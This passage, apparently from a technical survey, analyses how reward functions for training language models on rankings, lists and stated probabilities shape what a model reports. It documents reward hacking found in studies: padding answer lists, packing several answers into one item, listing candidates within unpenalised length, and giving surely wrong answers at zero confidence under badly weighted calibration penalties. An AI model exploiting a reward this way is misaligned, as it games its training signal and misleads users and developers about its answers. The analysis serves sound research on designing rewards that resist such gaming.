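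Without convexity, training can again get stuck at a local optimum. In the table, the order A, B, C is one under average precision. Swapping A and B leaves the reward at 0.733, swapping B and C lowers it to 0.700, and the best order is two swaps away. Calauzènes and Usunier drew beliefs at random and found that, with eight items, nearly 70% of them had several local optima under expected reciprocal rank. They also prove that DCG and NDCG have no inferior local optima.

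### Language models trained on NDCG

A *reranker* improves the order of passages that a fast search has found. A language model that writes out an order can train on NDCG directly, because reinforcement learning needs only the reward of each sampled order, not the reward's slope. The results on surrogates don't limit such a model, since it doesn't have to sort by one score per item, but the reward still determines which order is best.

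*A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes recent rerankers as mostly trained with GRPO but with different rewards. Rank-R1 gets a reward of 1 for naming the best passage and 0 otherwise, which gives it no incentive to order the other passages correctly. *REARANK* (2025) rewards a complete order, using NDCG over the top ten (NDCG@10) plus small rewards for correct formatting. *ConFit v3* (2026), which matches résumés to jobs, tried both approaches and found the second clearly better on NDCG@10 and on recall in the top ten. The approaches also differ in what the model writes, so the gap cannot be attributed to the reward alone.

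REARANK and ConFit v3 use the improvement over the order in which the passages arrived:

(new NDCG − old NDCG) / (best possible NDCG − old NDCG)

Subtracting the old NDCG is harmless, because the model's output cannot affect it. The division is another factor that depends on the truth. Suppose the passages arrive in the order X, P, Q, and the model believes Q is right with probability 0.55, P with probability 0.45 and X with probability 0. The honest order Q, P, X earns 1 if Q is right and 0 if P is right, because P has not moved, so its average reward is 0.55. The order P, Q, X earns 1 if P is right and (0.631 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.262 if Q is right, so its average reward is 0.594. This reward can therefore favour leaving two passages in their original order when the model believes they should be swapped.

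GRPO's arithmetic removes this distortion. All the outputs in a group answer the same question, so they share the same old NDCG and the same normaliser. Subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation cancels both. If nothing else in the reward varies within the group, DCG, NDCG and relative improvement give identical training signals. In the "jaguar" example, GRPO with an NDCG reward therefore favours A, B, C, as DCG does. But GRPO doesn't guarantee honesty in general, because the standard deviation also depends on the truth. With an NDCG reward, algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation still favour C, A, B.

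Extra reward terms can also change the best order. The reward in *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) is NDCG@10 plus half the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right item scores higher. In the example, that share averages 0.6 for A, B, C and 0.4 for C, A, B. The totals are 1.10 and 1.02, so sorting by probability (A, B, C) gives the higher combined reward.

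A good order at one step may not be best for the whole system. Many rerankers work through a long list in overlapping windows, and an early window mainly has to pass the right passages on to the next. *ReasonRank* (2025) argues that NDCG@10 is therefore poorly suited to scoring each window, and adds other terms to the reward, including similarity to a reference ranking. *QReason* (2026) trains a model to rewrite search queries and scores each rewrite by the NDCG@10 that a fixed reranker achieves with it. It adds a second reward based on the known relevant passages to discourage rewrites that only suit that reranker's quirks.

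NDCG rewards can still be identical for every output in a group, which partial credit was supposed to prevent. In *Re³Rank* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model wrote reasoning that a frozen scorer used to rank passages, and the reward was the resulting NDCG@10. The model's default outputs averaged 0.920, and the best of eight samples improved on that by only 0.019. All eight rewards were identical in 73% of the groups, so the reinforcement-learning runs used only the 6,633 questions on which the default output scored below 0.9.

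A high NDCG score can also make a ranking look better than it is. If A and B are right and C is wrong, the worst possible order, C, A, B, still earns 0.693. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013) prove in *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* that without a cutoff, the standard NDCG of every ranking method approaches 1 as the list grows. NDCG can still distinguish a better method from a worse one on large datasets, but the gap between their scores may be small.

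## Setting the length of a list

Position rewards elicit the order of a list when its length is fixed. If the model also chooses the length, a reward that gives credit for the right answer and no penalty for wrong ones favours the longest list the format allows. A penalty for each item or a score such as F1 can prevent this, but they set different cutoffs for including an answer, and some versions never favour more than one answer.

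### Why free guesses lead to padding

Suppose a model adds one more answer to the end of its list. If that answer has probability p of being correct, and a correct answer in that place adds w to the reward, the expected reward rises by w × p. The answers above keep their places and their credit, so nothing offsets the gain. The best list therefore contains every answer with nonzero probability, and the model can add answers with zero probability after them without lowering the expected reward.

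If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to 1912, 0.3 to 1913 and 0.2 to 1914, full credit for a hit anywhere gives expected rewards of 0.5, 0.8 and 1 for lists of one, two and three years. Reciprocal rank gives less credit for later places, but the expected reward still rises with each added year, from 0.5 to 0.65 to 0.717. Recall has the same fault when several items are right.

Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, tested this on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that answers chemistry questions by calling software tools. Each question had a reference sequence averaging 3.15 calls. One reward was recall, the share of the reference calls that the model made with the right arguments. After 100 training steps with this reward, the model made 18.33 calls per question, and about half repeated a tool it had already used. It chose 98% of the reference tools, but only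 20% of its calls matched one. On 97% of the questions, it used up its budget without giving an answer.

Three runs with F1 in the reward made between 3.06 and 3.16 calls per question and always finished. Only the reward differed between the runs, so this is unusually clean evidence, though it comes from one model and 200 test questions. One of the F1 rewards compared sets of tool names, so it didn't penalize repeated calls, yet the model trained with it repeated tools in only 0.6% of its calls. This suggests that models don't always learn to add padding that the reward doesn't penalize.

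Results are less clear for ranked lists of diagnoses and other medical answers. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) trained another seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on open-ended versions of medical exam questions, using three rewards, none of which penalized length. The model's lists averaged 5.94 items with full credit for a correct answer anywhere in the list, 16.97 with reciprocal rank, and 4.46 with reciprocal rank when a language model judged which items were correct.

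These lengths don't follow the strength of the incentive, since a hit far down the list scores higher under the first reward than under the second. Another reciprocal-rank run from the same starting model averaged 4.71 items, so the 16.97 may be due more to the run that produced it than to the reward. The judged version may have produced shorter lists because it accepted different wordings of an answer, whereas a grader that matches strings gives the model a reason to list several names for one disease. The study did not test this explanation.

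Other starting models produced much longer lists. Under the any-hit reward, four of the five averaged between 773 and 831 items, and under reciprocal rank, three averaged over 700. Taveekitworachai and colleagues suggest that the models began repeating items and became less likely to produce the token that ends the output. Repeats can't earn credit, so the incentive to cover more answers doesn't explain them, but neither reward discourages them. Even before training, the seven-billion-parameter model averaged 186 items when prompted to reason first.

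A measure that works well for comparing existing outputs can still be a poor training reward. Wang and colleagues checked several measures against 49 hand-labelled critiques before training their critique-writing model. With the strongest judging model and all the points in each critique included, recall agreed with the label on 46 critiques and F1 on 42. Yet recall led to padding when it was used as the reward. The check did not reveal this because the 49 critiques came from models that had not been trained on recall.

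### A charge for each item

The simplest fix is to subtract a fixed penalty c for every item on the list. If the correct answer earns full credit anywhere on the list, the expected reward is the sum of p − c over the items, where p is each item's probability of being correct. An item therefore belongs on the list if its probability exceeds c, regardless of the other items. For the belief above, a penalty of 0.25 makes "1912 and 1913" the best list.

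If no answer reaches the threshold, the best list is empty. The model can then abstain by listing nothing, provided the grader scores an empty list as zero, not as a formatting error. A designer can also penalize only wrong items. If each wrong item loses d points, listing an item raises the expected score when p exceeds d/(1 + d), so a penalty of one third gives the same 25% threshold.

Under reciprocal rank, a fixed penalty c per item means that answers further down the list need a higher probability. An answer in place r with probability p of being correct adds p/r on average, so it belongs on the list only if p/r exceeds c. With c = 0.1, the first answer needs a probability above 10%, the second above 20% and the third above 30%. The model should then leave 1914, at 20%, off the list, although it should include an answer with the same probability if that were its best guess.

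Making the penalty shrink with each place's weight restores a single threshold. If a correct answer in place r adds w to the score, filling that place subtracts c × w whether or not the answer is right. Each item then changes the expected score by w × (p − c), which is positive exactly when p exceeds c. The total penalty depends only on the length of the list, so there is still an incentive to put likelier answers first. With weights of 1/r and c = 0.25, the penalties for the first three places are 0.25, 0.125 and 0.083. The best report for the example belief is "1912, 1913, stop", an ordering with a cutoff, which a designer may have wanted. The incentive to stop is weak near the threshold, since adding 1914 would lower the expected score by only 0.017.

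Exam scoring offers an older version of the same idea. In 1953 the American psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed that students strike out the options they believe to be wrong. On a question with k options, striking a wrong option earns one point and striking the right one costs k − 1 points. If an option has probability p of being right, striking it earns on average

(1 − p) − (k − 1)p = 1 − kp

This is positive when p is below 1/k, so a student should strike every option that is less likely to be right than a random guess. With three years to choose from, the student strikes 1913 and 1914, because their probabilities, 0.3 and 0.2, are both below one third. The remaining options form a list, and its score is exactly k times what flat credit with a deduction of 1/k per item would give. Raising the penalty from 2 points to 3 would lower the threshold to 25% and leave 1913 on the list. Coombs's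 method needs a fixed set of options, so for a free-text question the scorer has to choose a deduction per item instead of using 1/k.

### Length penalties with free room or a steep slope

A length penalty that starts far above the reference length leaves room for padding. In *MaskSearch*, Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025) trained models to fill in missing passages of text using a search tool. Their first reward measured word recall, and the model filled its answers with irrelevant information. Their second subtracted 0.2 each time the answer's length doubled beyond eight times the reference length, up to 0.8. The answers became much shorter, but the model still gamed the reward by listing candidate answers within the unpenalized length.

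Under the formula, if the right answer is one word, the model can list eight one-word candidates without penalty. Going from eight to sixteen is worthwhile if the eight extra candidates have a combined probability above 20%. Beyond 128 words, adding more words again carries no penalty.

Wu and colleagues finally used a language model's judgement of each answer as right or wrong as the reward. In the judge's assessment, this reward beat recall by 34.71 points and the penalised version by 19.48. These margins are probably somewhat inflated, because a Qwen model of the same size supplied both the reward and the evaluation. Like scoring a single answer, a right-or-wrong judgement also gives the model no reason to report a close second candidate.

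Taveekitworachai and colleagues tried a penalty that begins with the second item. They multiplied the reward for a list of m items by

max(0, 1 − λ(m − 1))

where λ sets the strictness. Multiplying differs from subtracting a cost, because each new item also shrinks the credit for the answers above it. Under reciprocal rank, a second answer with probability p₂ pays only if (p₁ + p₂/2)(1 − λ) exceeds p₁, which means that p₂/p₁ must exceed 2λ/(1 − λ). Once λ reaches one third, the second answer would have to be likelier than the first, so the best list always has one item.

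The table sets this prediction beside their results for the seven-billion-parameter model. A language model decided whether the list contained the right answer.

| λ | Smallest p₂/p₁ at which a second answer pays | Average items | Right answer on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any above zero | 4.71 | 55.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 1.52 | 36.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 1.16 | 28.6% |
| 0.5 | Never pays | 1.01 | 26.0% |
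| 0.7 | Never pays | 1.05 | 27.4% |
| 0.9 | Never pays | 1.03 | 27.1% |

The close match suggests that the loss of coverage comes more from the formula than from a failure of training. At λ = 0.3, the model should name a second diagnosis only when it is nearly as likely as the first. If the first has a probability of 20% and the second 15%, the best list under the formula leaves out the second, although a doctor would probably want to see it.

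### F1 and its moving threshold

F1 needs no separate charge, because extra items lower precision. Suppose exactly one answer is right. A list of m items that contains it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/m, so its F1 is

2/(m + 1)

A list that contains the correct answer has an F1 of 1 if it has one item, 0.667 if it has two and 0.5 if it has three. The expected F1 is this score times the combined probability of the listed answers. If three years have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, listing the most likely one, two or three gives an expected F1 of 0.5, 0.533 or 0.5, so the best list has two years. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the expected scores are 0.6, 0.533 and 0.5, so the best list has one.

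To see where F1 draws the line, let S be the combined probability of the m answers already listed. Adding an answer with probability p changes the expected F1 from 2S/(m + 1) to 2(S + p)/(m + 2). The second number is larger when

p > S/(m + 1)

The right-hand side is half the expected F1 of the list so far, so the threshold for adding an answer depends on the answers already listed. An answer with probability 0.28 should be added after a first answer at 0.5, where the threshold is 0.25, but not after one at 0.6, where it is 0.3. If ten answers each have a probability of 0.1, the best list contains all ten.

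Under F1, users can't assume that a second answer's probability is above any particular figure, and they can't rely on the order of the answers, which F1 ignores. F1 is reasonable if the designer wants the best compromise between precision and recall, but not if users are told they will see "every diagnosis above 10%". A fixed penalty of 0.1 per listed answer would elicit that list.

The probability an answer needs to belong on the list also depends on whether more than one answer can be right. Suppose that exactly one of two answers is right, and the second has probability q. Listing both scores 2/3 and listing only the first scores 1 − q on average, so the second belongs if q is above one third. If the first answer is certainly right and the second is also right with probability q, listing both scores 2/3 + q/3 on average and listing only the first scores 1 − q/3. The second then belongs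 only if q is above one half. An answer with a probability of 40% should therefore be listed in the first case but not in the second.

Developers have often turned to F1 after another reward failed. In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions with a simulated search engine. In preliminary runs with a reward they describe as exact match, the model wrote very long answers, which were more likely to include the right one. A strict comparison would give such answers no credit, so their check presumably accepted any text that contained the right answer. They switched to word-level F1 but reported no figures for the change.

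Word-level F1, which treats each word of the answer as a list item, limits this padding but doesn't remove the incentive to hedge. When the reference is a single word such as "1912", the answer "1912 1913" scores 0.533 on average under the example belief, compared with 0.5 for "1912" alone.

Applying a pass mark to F1 once again lets a model add some padding without penalty. In the final version of their reward, Wang and colleagues gave a critique full process credit if its F1 against the human critique was above 0.5, and none otherwise. If the human made four points and the model covers all four, the model can add seven wrong ones and still pass with an F1 of 0.533. An eighth would lower F1 to exactly 0.5 and lose the credit.

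### How a bonus for any hit weakens F1

Some questions have several valid answers, and a model trained on one reference answer loses credit for finding the others. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A2Search*, collected alternative answers for 19% of about 50,000 training questions and rewarded the model for covering them. An output in the wrong format earns 0, and a well-formed output with no right answer earns 0.1. If at least one answer is right, the reward is

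1 − α(1 − F1)

The parameter α sets how much a low F1 reduces the score. At α = 0.2, any list with a right answer scores more than 0.8, however many wrong answers it also contains. The table applies the formula to a question with one right answer and three candidates believed to have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The best list is in bold.

| Years listed | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
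| 1912 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 1912 and 1913 | 0.767 | 0.713 | **0.607** |
| All three | **0.900** | **0.800** | 0.600 |

At α = 0.8 the reward behaves much like F1, and for the belief of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 it also favours a single year. At α = 0.2 it favours all three years under both beliefs. Each wrong answer lowers the reward by less than the one before it. When the list already covers nearly all the probability, adding a fourth answer raises the expected reward if its probability is above about 2.6%, and adding a tenth does so if its probability is above about 0.5%.

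Zhang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model at all three settings. The number of answers rose quickly at 0.2, settled at a moderate level at 0.4 and stayed close to one at 0.8, which is the predicted order. They chose 0.4, and the resulting model averaged 1.51 answers per question across eight benchmarks, giving a single answer about 75% of the time. That is fewer answers than the table might suggest. The model may have been fairly sure of most answers after searching, or training may not have led it to the best list. We can't tell these explanations apart from the answer counts without a measure of the model's beliefs.

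On four benchmarks that require several steps of searching, the model averaged an F1 of 48.4%, against 44.4% for one trained on the same questions with a single reference answer each. The extra answers therefore improved recall by more than they reduced precision. When the model gives two answers, however, a reader can't tell whether it found two valid answers or is unsure which one is right. The reward gives the model no reason to distinguish these cases, and doing so would require it to report something more, such as its confidence in each answer.

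### A reward for short lists that elicits one answer

Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, wanted a model to begin with a concise but complete list of possible diagnoses, request tests, and then settle on one. For a list of n diagnoses with the right one in place i, their reward is

e^(−i/τ) / (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ))

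The right diagnosis gets more credit the higher it appears in the list, and the parameter τ sets how quickly the credit falls. If two lists both contain the right diagnosis in the same place, the shorter one provably gets more credit, but this comparison leaves out the risk that the shorter list omits the right diagnosis.

The division makes the credits for the n places add up to 1, so the expected reward is a weighted average of the model's probabilities for the listed diagnoses. This average can't exceed the largest of those probabilities, so a list containing only the most probable diagnosis has at least as high an expected reward as any longer list, whatever the value of τ. For probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the τ of 0.8 used in the first stage, lists of one, two and three diagnoses have expected rewards of 0.5, 0.455 and 0.440.

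To encourage a broad search, Hua and colleagues set τ lower in the first stage than in the second, where it is 1.5. A lower τ reduces the loss from adding a second diagnosis, from 0.068 to 0.045 in this example, but never turns it into a gain. The formula rewards the honest order for a list of fixed length, but when the model chooses the length, its best report is the same as under a plain 0/1 reward.

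Another part of the reward might make the longer list score higher. The model earns a bonus of 0.1 if the tests it requests can distinguish between the diagnoses it has listed. If a list of one can't earn the bonus, listing two diagnoses in the example is worth 0.555, compared with 0.5 for listing one. The length of the list would then depend on the bonus, not on the formula designed to control it. A more direct fix is to drop the division and, for each diagnosis listed, subtract c times the credit for its place. The model then does best by listing every diagnosis with a probability above c, in order of probability.

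### Several answers packed into one item

Length penalties work only if the grader can count answers, and a model can avoid them by putting several answers into one item. Doing this also raises the score under reciprocal rank. If "1912, 1913 or 1914" counts as a hit in first place, it scores 1, while an honest list of the three years as separate items has an expected score of 0.717.

Taveekitworachai and colleagues found this in a model they trained to give a single answer. Their checker gave full credit if the right answer appeared anywhere in the model's final text, and the model learned to write several answers inside the one answer box. When a judging model was instructed to penalise this, the trained model scored 25.2%, against 43.2% for the untrained model. The trained model also put several answers in single items when it wrote ranked lists, and the judge found a right answer in only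 3.6% of the lists.

They saw a related problem when they simplified the judging model's instructions in their ranked-list training. The trained model produced vague or grouped answers that earned high training rewards, and its mean reciprocal rank under the stricter judge fell from 0.487 to 0.262.

Hua and colleagues also found that their judging model favoured vague diagnoses that fit many diseases. For 384 of their 959 training cases, the original report listed similar diseases that the doctors had ruled out. Hua and colleagues gave these lists to the judging model as known wrong answers. If a proposed diagnosis matches most of the diseases on the list, the judging model treats it as too vague, gives it no credit and subtracts 0.3.

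## Asking for a probability with each answer

Even an honestly ordered list doesn't show how likely each answer is. A direct remedy is for the model to write a probability next to each answer. But the model also chooses which answers to give probabilities for, and a reward with the wrong weights can favour an answer that is certain to be wrong, as in the earlier 1066 example.

### One answer and one probability

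Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, gives an answer, comments on what might be wrong with it, and states a probability q that the answer is right. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty for q. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q².

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

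p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

The expected score is highest when the stated probability q equals p, the probability the model actually gives its answer. That score is p², which rises with p, so the model does best by naming its most probable answer and stating its actual probability. If it gives 1912 a probability of 0.5, 1913 a probability of 0.3 and 1914 a probability of 0.2, "1912, 50%" earns 0.25 on average and "1913, 30%" earns 0.09. An obviously wrong year stated at 0% earns nothing.

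This result depends on the weight of the penalty. If the designer multiplies the Brier penalty by k, an answer given with its true probability p of being right earns p − kp(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p exceeds 1 − 1/k. With k = 2, an answer with a 40% chance of being right earns −0.08, so the model scores higher by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a probability of 0%, which earns 0. Keeping k at or below 1 removes this incentive.

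No weight makes the ordinary logarithmic penalty safe. With a weight of 1, an honest answer earns

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

At p = 0.3, an honest answer has an expected score of about −0.31, while an answer that is certain to be wrong scores 0 if the model gives it a probability of 0%. The model therefore scores better by answering in good faith only when its best answer has a probability above about 65%. A smaller weight on the logarithmic penalty lowers this threshold but never removes it, because the penalty has no upper bound.

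Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, give a test that covers all such rewards. If the reward is proper for the stated probability q, a model can't gain by deliberately giving an answer less likely to be right, provided that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every allowed q. This is because, with q held fixed, a slightly likelier answer changes the expected reward in proportion to the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. The reward for a right answer rises with q and the reward for a wrong one falls, so only the lowest allowed q needs checking. RLCR just passes, since both rewards are 0 at q = 0. The logarithmic version fails badly, since at q = 0.01 a right answer earns −3.61 and a wrong one −0.01.

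One repair that passes the test is to have the format limit stated probabilities to between 1/203 and 202/203 and to use a logarithmic penalty with a weight of about 0.19.

### What models learned from these rewards

Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, where answering requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins.

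On HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, the model trained on a 0/1 reward had a calibration error of 0.37 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The model trained with RLCR had an error of 0.03 and an accuracy of 62.1%. On mathematics, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. The improvement carried over only partly to new subjects. On six other datasets, the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA had an error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 after 0/1 training and 0.40 before any training.

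Most of the gain came from the reward rather than from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. Adding this analysis to the 0/1-trained model reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without the analysis step had an error of 0.09, and its outputs were less than half as long.

The warnings about unsafe weights also proved correct in training, though not on every task. Damani and colleagues built a small task in which the model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicts the next. The model could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. Trained with the logarithmic version of the reward, it did so almost every time and its accuracy was zero, compared with 34.4% under RLCR. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the logarithmic version did not collapse, and its accuracy reached 59.5%.

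Tan and colleagues also found gaming on ordinary datasets. The table shows the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on their version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus 2 × Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
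| Correctness minus 0.19 × logarithmic penalty | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

The two unsafe rewards reduce accuracy proportionally more on harder questions, where, according to the algebra, a deliberately wrong answer earns more reward. On one mathematics dataset, both reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every level of difficulty. On another, the doubled Brier penalty made little difference, so a good result on one dataset is only weak evidence that a reward will be safe on another.

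Some of the gaming consisted of answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A designer who wants the model to decline when its confidence is below 50% might accept this, and the doubled Brier penalty sets that threshold. But the grader treats "Unknown" and an absurd year alike, so the reward doesn't favour the honest refusal.

Another approach compares the model's attempts with one another instead of using the probability scale. In *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026) penalise the model unless its stated confidence is at least 0.05 higher for its right attempts at a question than for its wrong ones. They argue that a 0/1 label is not a calibrated target for a confidence, which is true of a single label, but a proper score needs the labels to be right only on average over many questions. Confidences of 0.95 and 0.90 satisfy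 the comparison as well as 0.55 and 0.50 do, so a model can learn to order its attempts without being right 90% of the time when it states "90%".

### Several answers, each with a probability

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to a fixed number K of different answers. The model reasons about the candidates together, then writes K answers with a probability for each. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty over the K answers. Fixing K removes the incentive to pad the list.

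An item with probability p of being right and a stated probability q contributes, on average,

p − (q − p)²/K − p(1 − p)/K

The best q is again p, so an honest item contributes p − p(1 − p)/K. This rises with p, so the best set is the K most probable answers. With K = 3, the three years contribute 0.417, 0.230 and 0.147, for a total of 0.793.

The total reward is the same whatever order the answers are in. A reader can still rank them by their stated probabilities, but if a product displays only the first answer, it may not be showing the most likely one. Adding a small reciprocal-rank reward would fix this. Both parts of the reward favour the same K answers, so the model would score best by listing those answers from most to least likely, with its honest probability for each.

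Puri and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model with K = 3 on three datasets. In DDXPlus, the model reads a patient's symptoms and history, and several diagnoses may count as correct. In their version of HotpotQA, each question has one correct answer, and some paragraphs are missing. MBPP consists of short Python tasks, for which many programs can be correct. For comparison, they sampled a single-answer RLCR model three times and treated the samples as a set. Each cell of the table shows the result for the single-answer model first, then the result for the model trained on sets.

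| Dataset | Correct answers per set | Accuracy of a single answer | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | 0.65 → 0.77 | 55% → 43% | 1,378 → 510 |
| HotpotQA, modified | 0.22 → 0.27 | 17% → 19% | 1,782 → 622 |
| MBPP | 0.89 → 1.38 | 27% → 48% | 518 → 251 |

The single answer is the first on the list for the set-trained model and a randomly chosen sample for the other model. The set-trained model found more correct answers. It also used far fewer tokens, because it reasoned once instead of three times.

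The loss of 12 points on DDXPlus matters if users act on the first diagnosis. Part of the cause could be that the reward doesn't depend on the order of the answers, but Puri and colleagues report that the model does treat its first answer as the most likely. The format may also contribute, since the single-answer model got the first diagnosis right only 32% of the time when asked for three without further training.

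Calibration was excellent on DDXPlus, with an error of 0.01 for the first answer. The error was still 0.37 on MBPP and 0.31 on HotpotQA, where the single-answer RLCR model had a much lower error of 0.13.

Puri and colleagues trace the HotpotQA failure to the model's strong tendency to make its probabilities add up to one. The right answer was in the set less than 30% of the time, so honest probabilities should usually have added up to much less than one. The format rule allowed lower totals, since it cancelled the reward only when the total exceeded one, but training never overcame the tendency.

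The division by K may have made this harder to correct. If the answers in a set have probabilities of 0.19, 0.05 and 0.03 and the model states 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the overstatement lowers its score by only 0.06 on average, while each right answer adds a full point. A larger weight on the penalty would strengthen the incentive to state honest probabilities, and by the test above, the weight can be as large as K without making a surely wrong answer attractive. A "none of these" item might also help, because honest probabilities would then add up to one.

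### Near-copies that each earn credit

Counting right answers also requires a rule for telling answers apart. The reward is zero if two answers match after simple text normalisation, so the model can't gain by repeating an answer word for word. It can't gain by rewording an answer either if the grader accepts only one exact wording of each.

When the answers are programs, a model can score higher by repeating one approach than by trying several, because any program that passes the tests is correct. Suppose one approach works with probability 0.6. Three copies of it with trivial changes succeed or fail together, and they earn 3 × 0.6 − 0.24 = 1.56 on average. Three different approaches, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, earn 1.07 on average.

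In their evaluation on MBPP, Puri and colleagues counted programs as different if their syntax trees differed. To illustrate diversity, they show three programs that check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of these convert the numbers to text and compare the lengths, and differ only in which intermediate results they store. Some of the rise from 0.89 to 1.38 correct programs per set may therefore come from near-copies, although near-copies can't explain the better accuracy of the first program.

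The same loophole exists for text when a judging model accepts synonyms, since "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" could each earn a point. To prevent this, the grader has to group equivalent answers and give credit once per group.

### Full distributions and the choice of score

When the possible answers form a short list, the model can give each one a probability. The Brier penalty sums the squared differences between these probabilities and the outcomes (1 for the true answer, 0 for the others), and the logarithmic penalty is −log of the probability given to the true answer. Because the answers are fixed in advance, the model can't avoid the penalty by choosing an answer that is almost certainly wrong, so a separate correctness term is unnecessary and even an unbounded score is safe in this respect.

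The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the true answer, while the Brier score also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other options. Suppose the true year is 1912, and the first number in each forecast is its probability. The forecasts (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) have the same logarithmic penalty, but their Brier penalties are 0.38 and 0.5. Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, use the sum of the two scores to train a model that outputs probabilities for a given set of options. They reason that the logarithmic score penalizes confident errors heavily, while the Brier score is bounded and takes every option into account. The sum is a proper score because both of its parts are.

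In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared five strictly proper scores as rewards, keeping everything else in training the same. They trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events and tested it on 965 more. Besides the Brier and logarithmic scores, they used the *spherical score*, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(q² + (1 − q)²), where q is the forecast probability of yes. The other two scores came from the *beta family*. Beta(2,8) is most sensitive at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) is most sensitive near one half.

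| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.110 |

Lower is better in both columns. The table compares one training run per reward. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier runs with three seeds, the small differences in overall performance depended on the seed, so the table is no reason to prefer one of these two rewards over the other.

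Beta(8,8) did clearly worse, probably because its formula gives little weight to errors at low probabilities. With both scores scaled to the same total weight, the penalty for stating 15% when the belief is 5% is about a hundredth as large under Beta(8,8) as under the Brier score, while the penalty for stating 55% when the belief is 45% is about three times as large. Only 27% of the training events happened, so many forecasts should have been in the low range. A proper score guarantees that the honest report is best, but the margin may be too small for training to detect.

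Scores can also penalize overconfidence and underconfidence differently. The Brier score gives the same penalty for overstating a probability by 0.2 as for understating it by 0.2. Tan and colleagues designed proper rewards that penalize one error more than the other, and the trained models mostly leaned towards the error with the smaller penalty.

### Floors under the logarithmic score

The logarithmic penalty is infinite when the model gives the true answer zero probability, so developers usually cap it. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to search for evidence and forecast events with several outcomes, shows that the capped version is not exactly proper.

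Suppose the grader scores any probability below 0.01 as if it were 0.01, and the model believes that some answer has a 2% chance. If the model states 0% instead, the grader counts it as 1%, which lowers the model's expected score by 0.02 × log 2 = 0.014. But the model can now spread the 2% over the other answers, which raises its expected score by 0.020, for a net gain of about 0.006. By the same calculation, when the floor is small, the model scores higher by stating zero for any answer whose probability is less than about 2.7 times the floor.

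With a floor of 0.001, the effect covers only answers below about 0.3%, which is harmless in most uses but not for forecasts of rare disasters. A simple alternative for yes-or-no questions, used by Turtel and colleagues, is to clip the forecast itself to between 0.001 and 0.999 before scoring it. A forecast of 0 then counts as 0.1% for "yes" and 99.9% for "no". The model gains nothing by understating a small probability, and the score remains proper. For their main results, Ye and colleagues used the Brier score, which needs no floor.

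### Subtracting the answer's own probability

A model that answers many times also produces a distribution, namely the frequencies of its answers, which a 0/1 reward pushes towards all or nothing. Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, splits this reward into two parts. If the model gives answer a with probability q(a), and a* is the correct answer, then

q(a*) = ½ × (2q(a*) − Σ q(a)²) + ½ × Σ q(a)²

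The left side is the model's accuracy. The first bracket on the right is the Brier score with its sign reversed and a constant added, so it is highest on average when the frequencies match the belief. The last term rises whenever the model concentrates on one answer, right or wrong.

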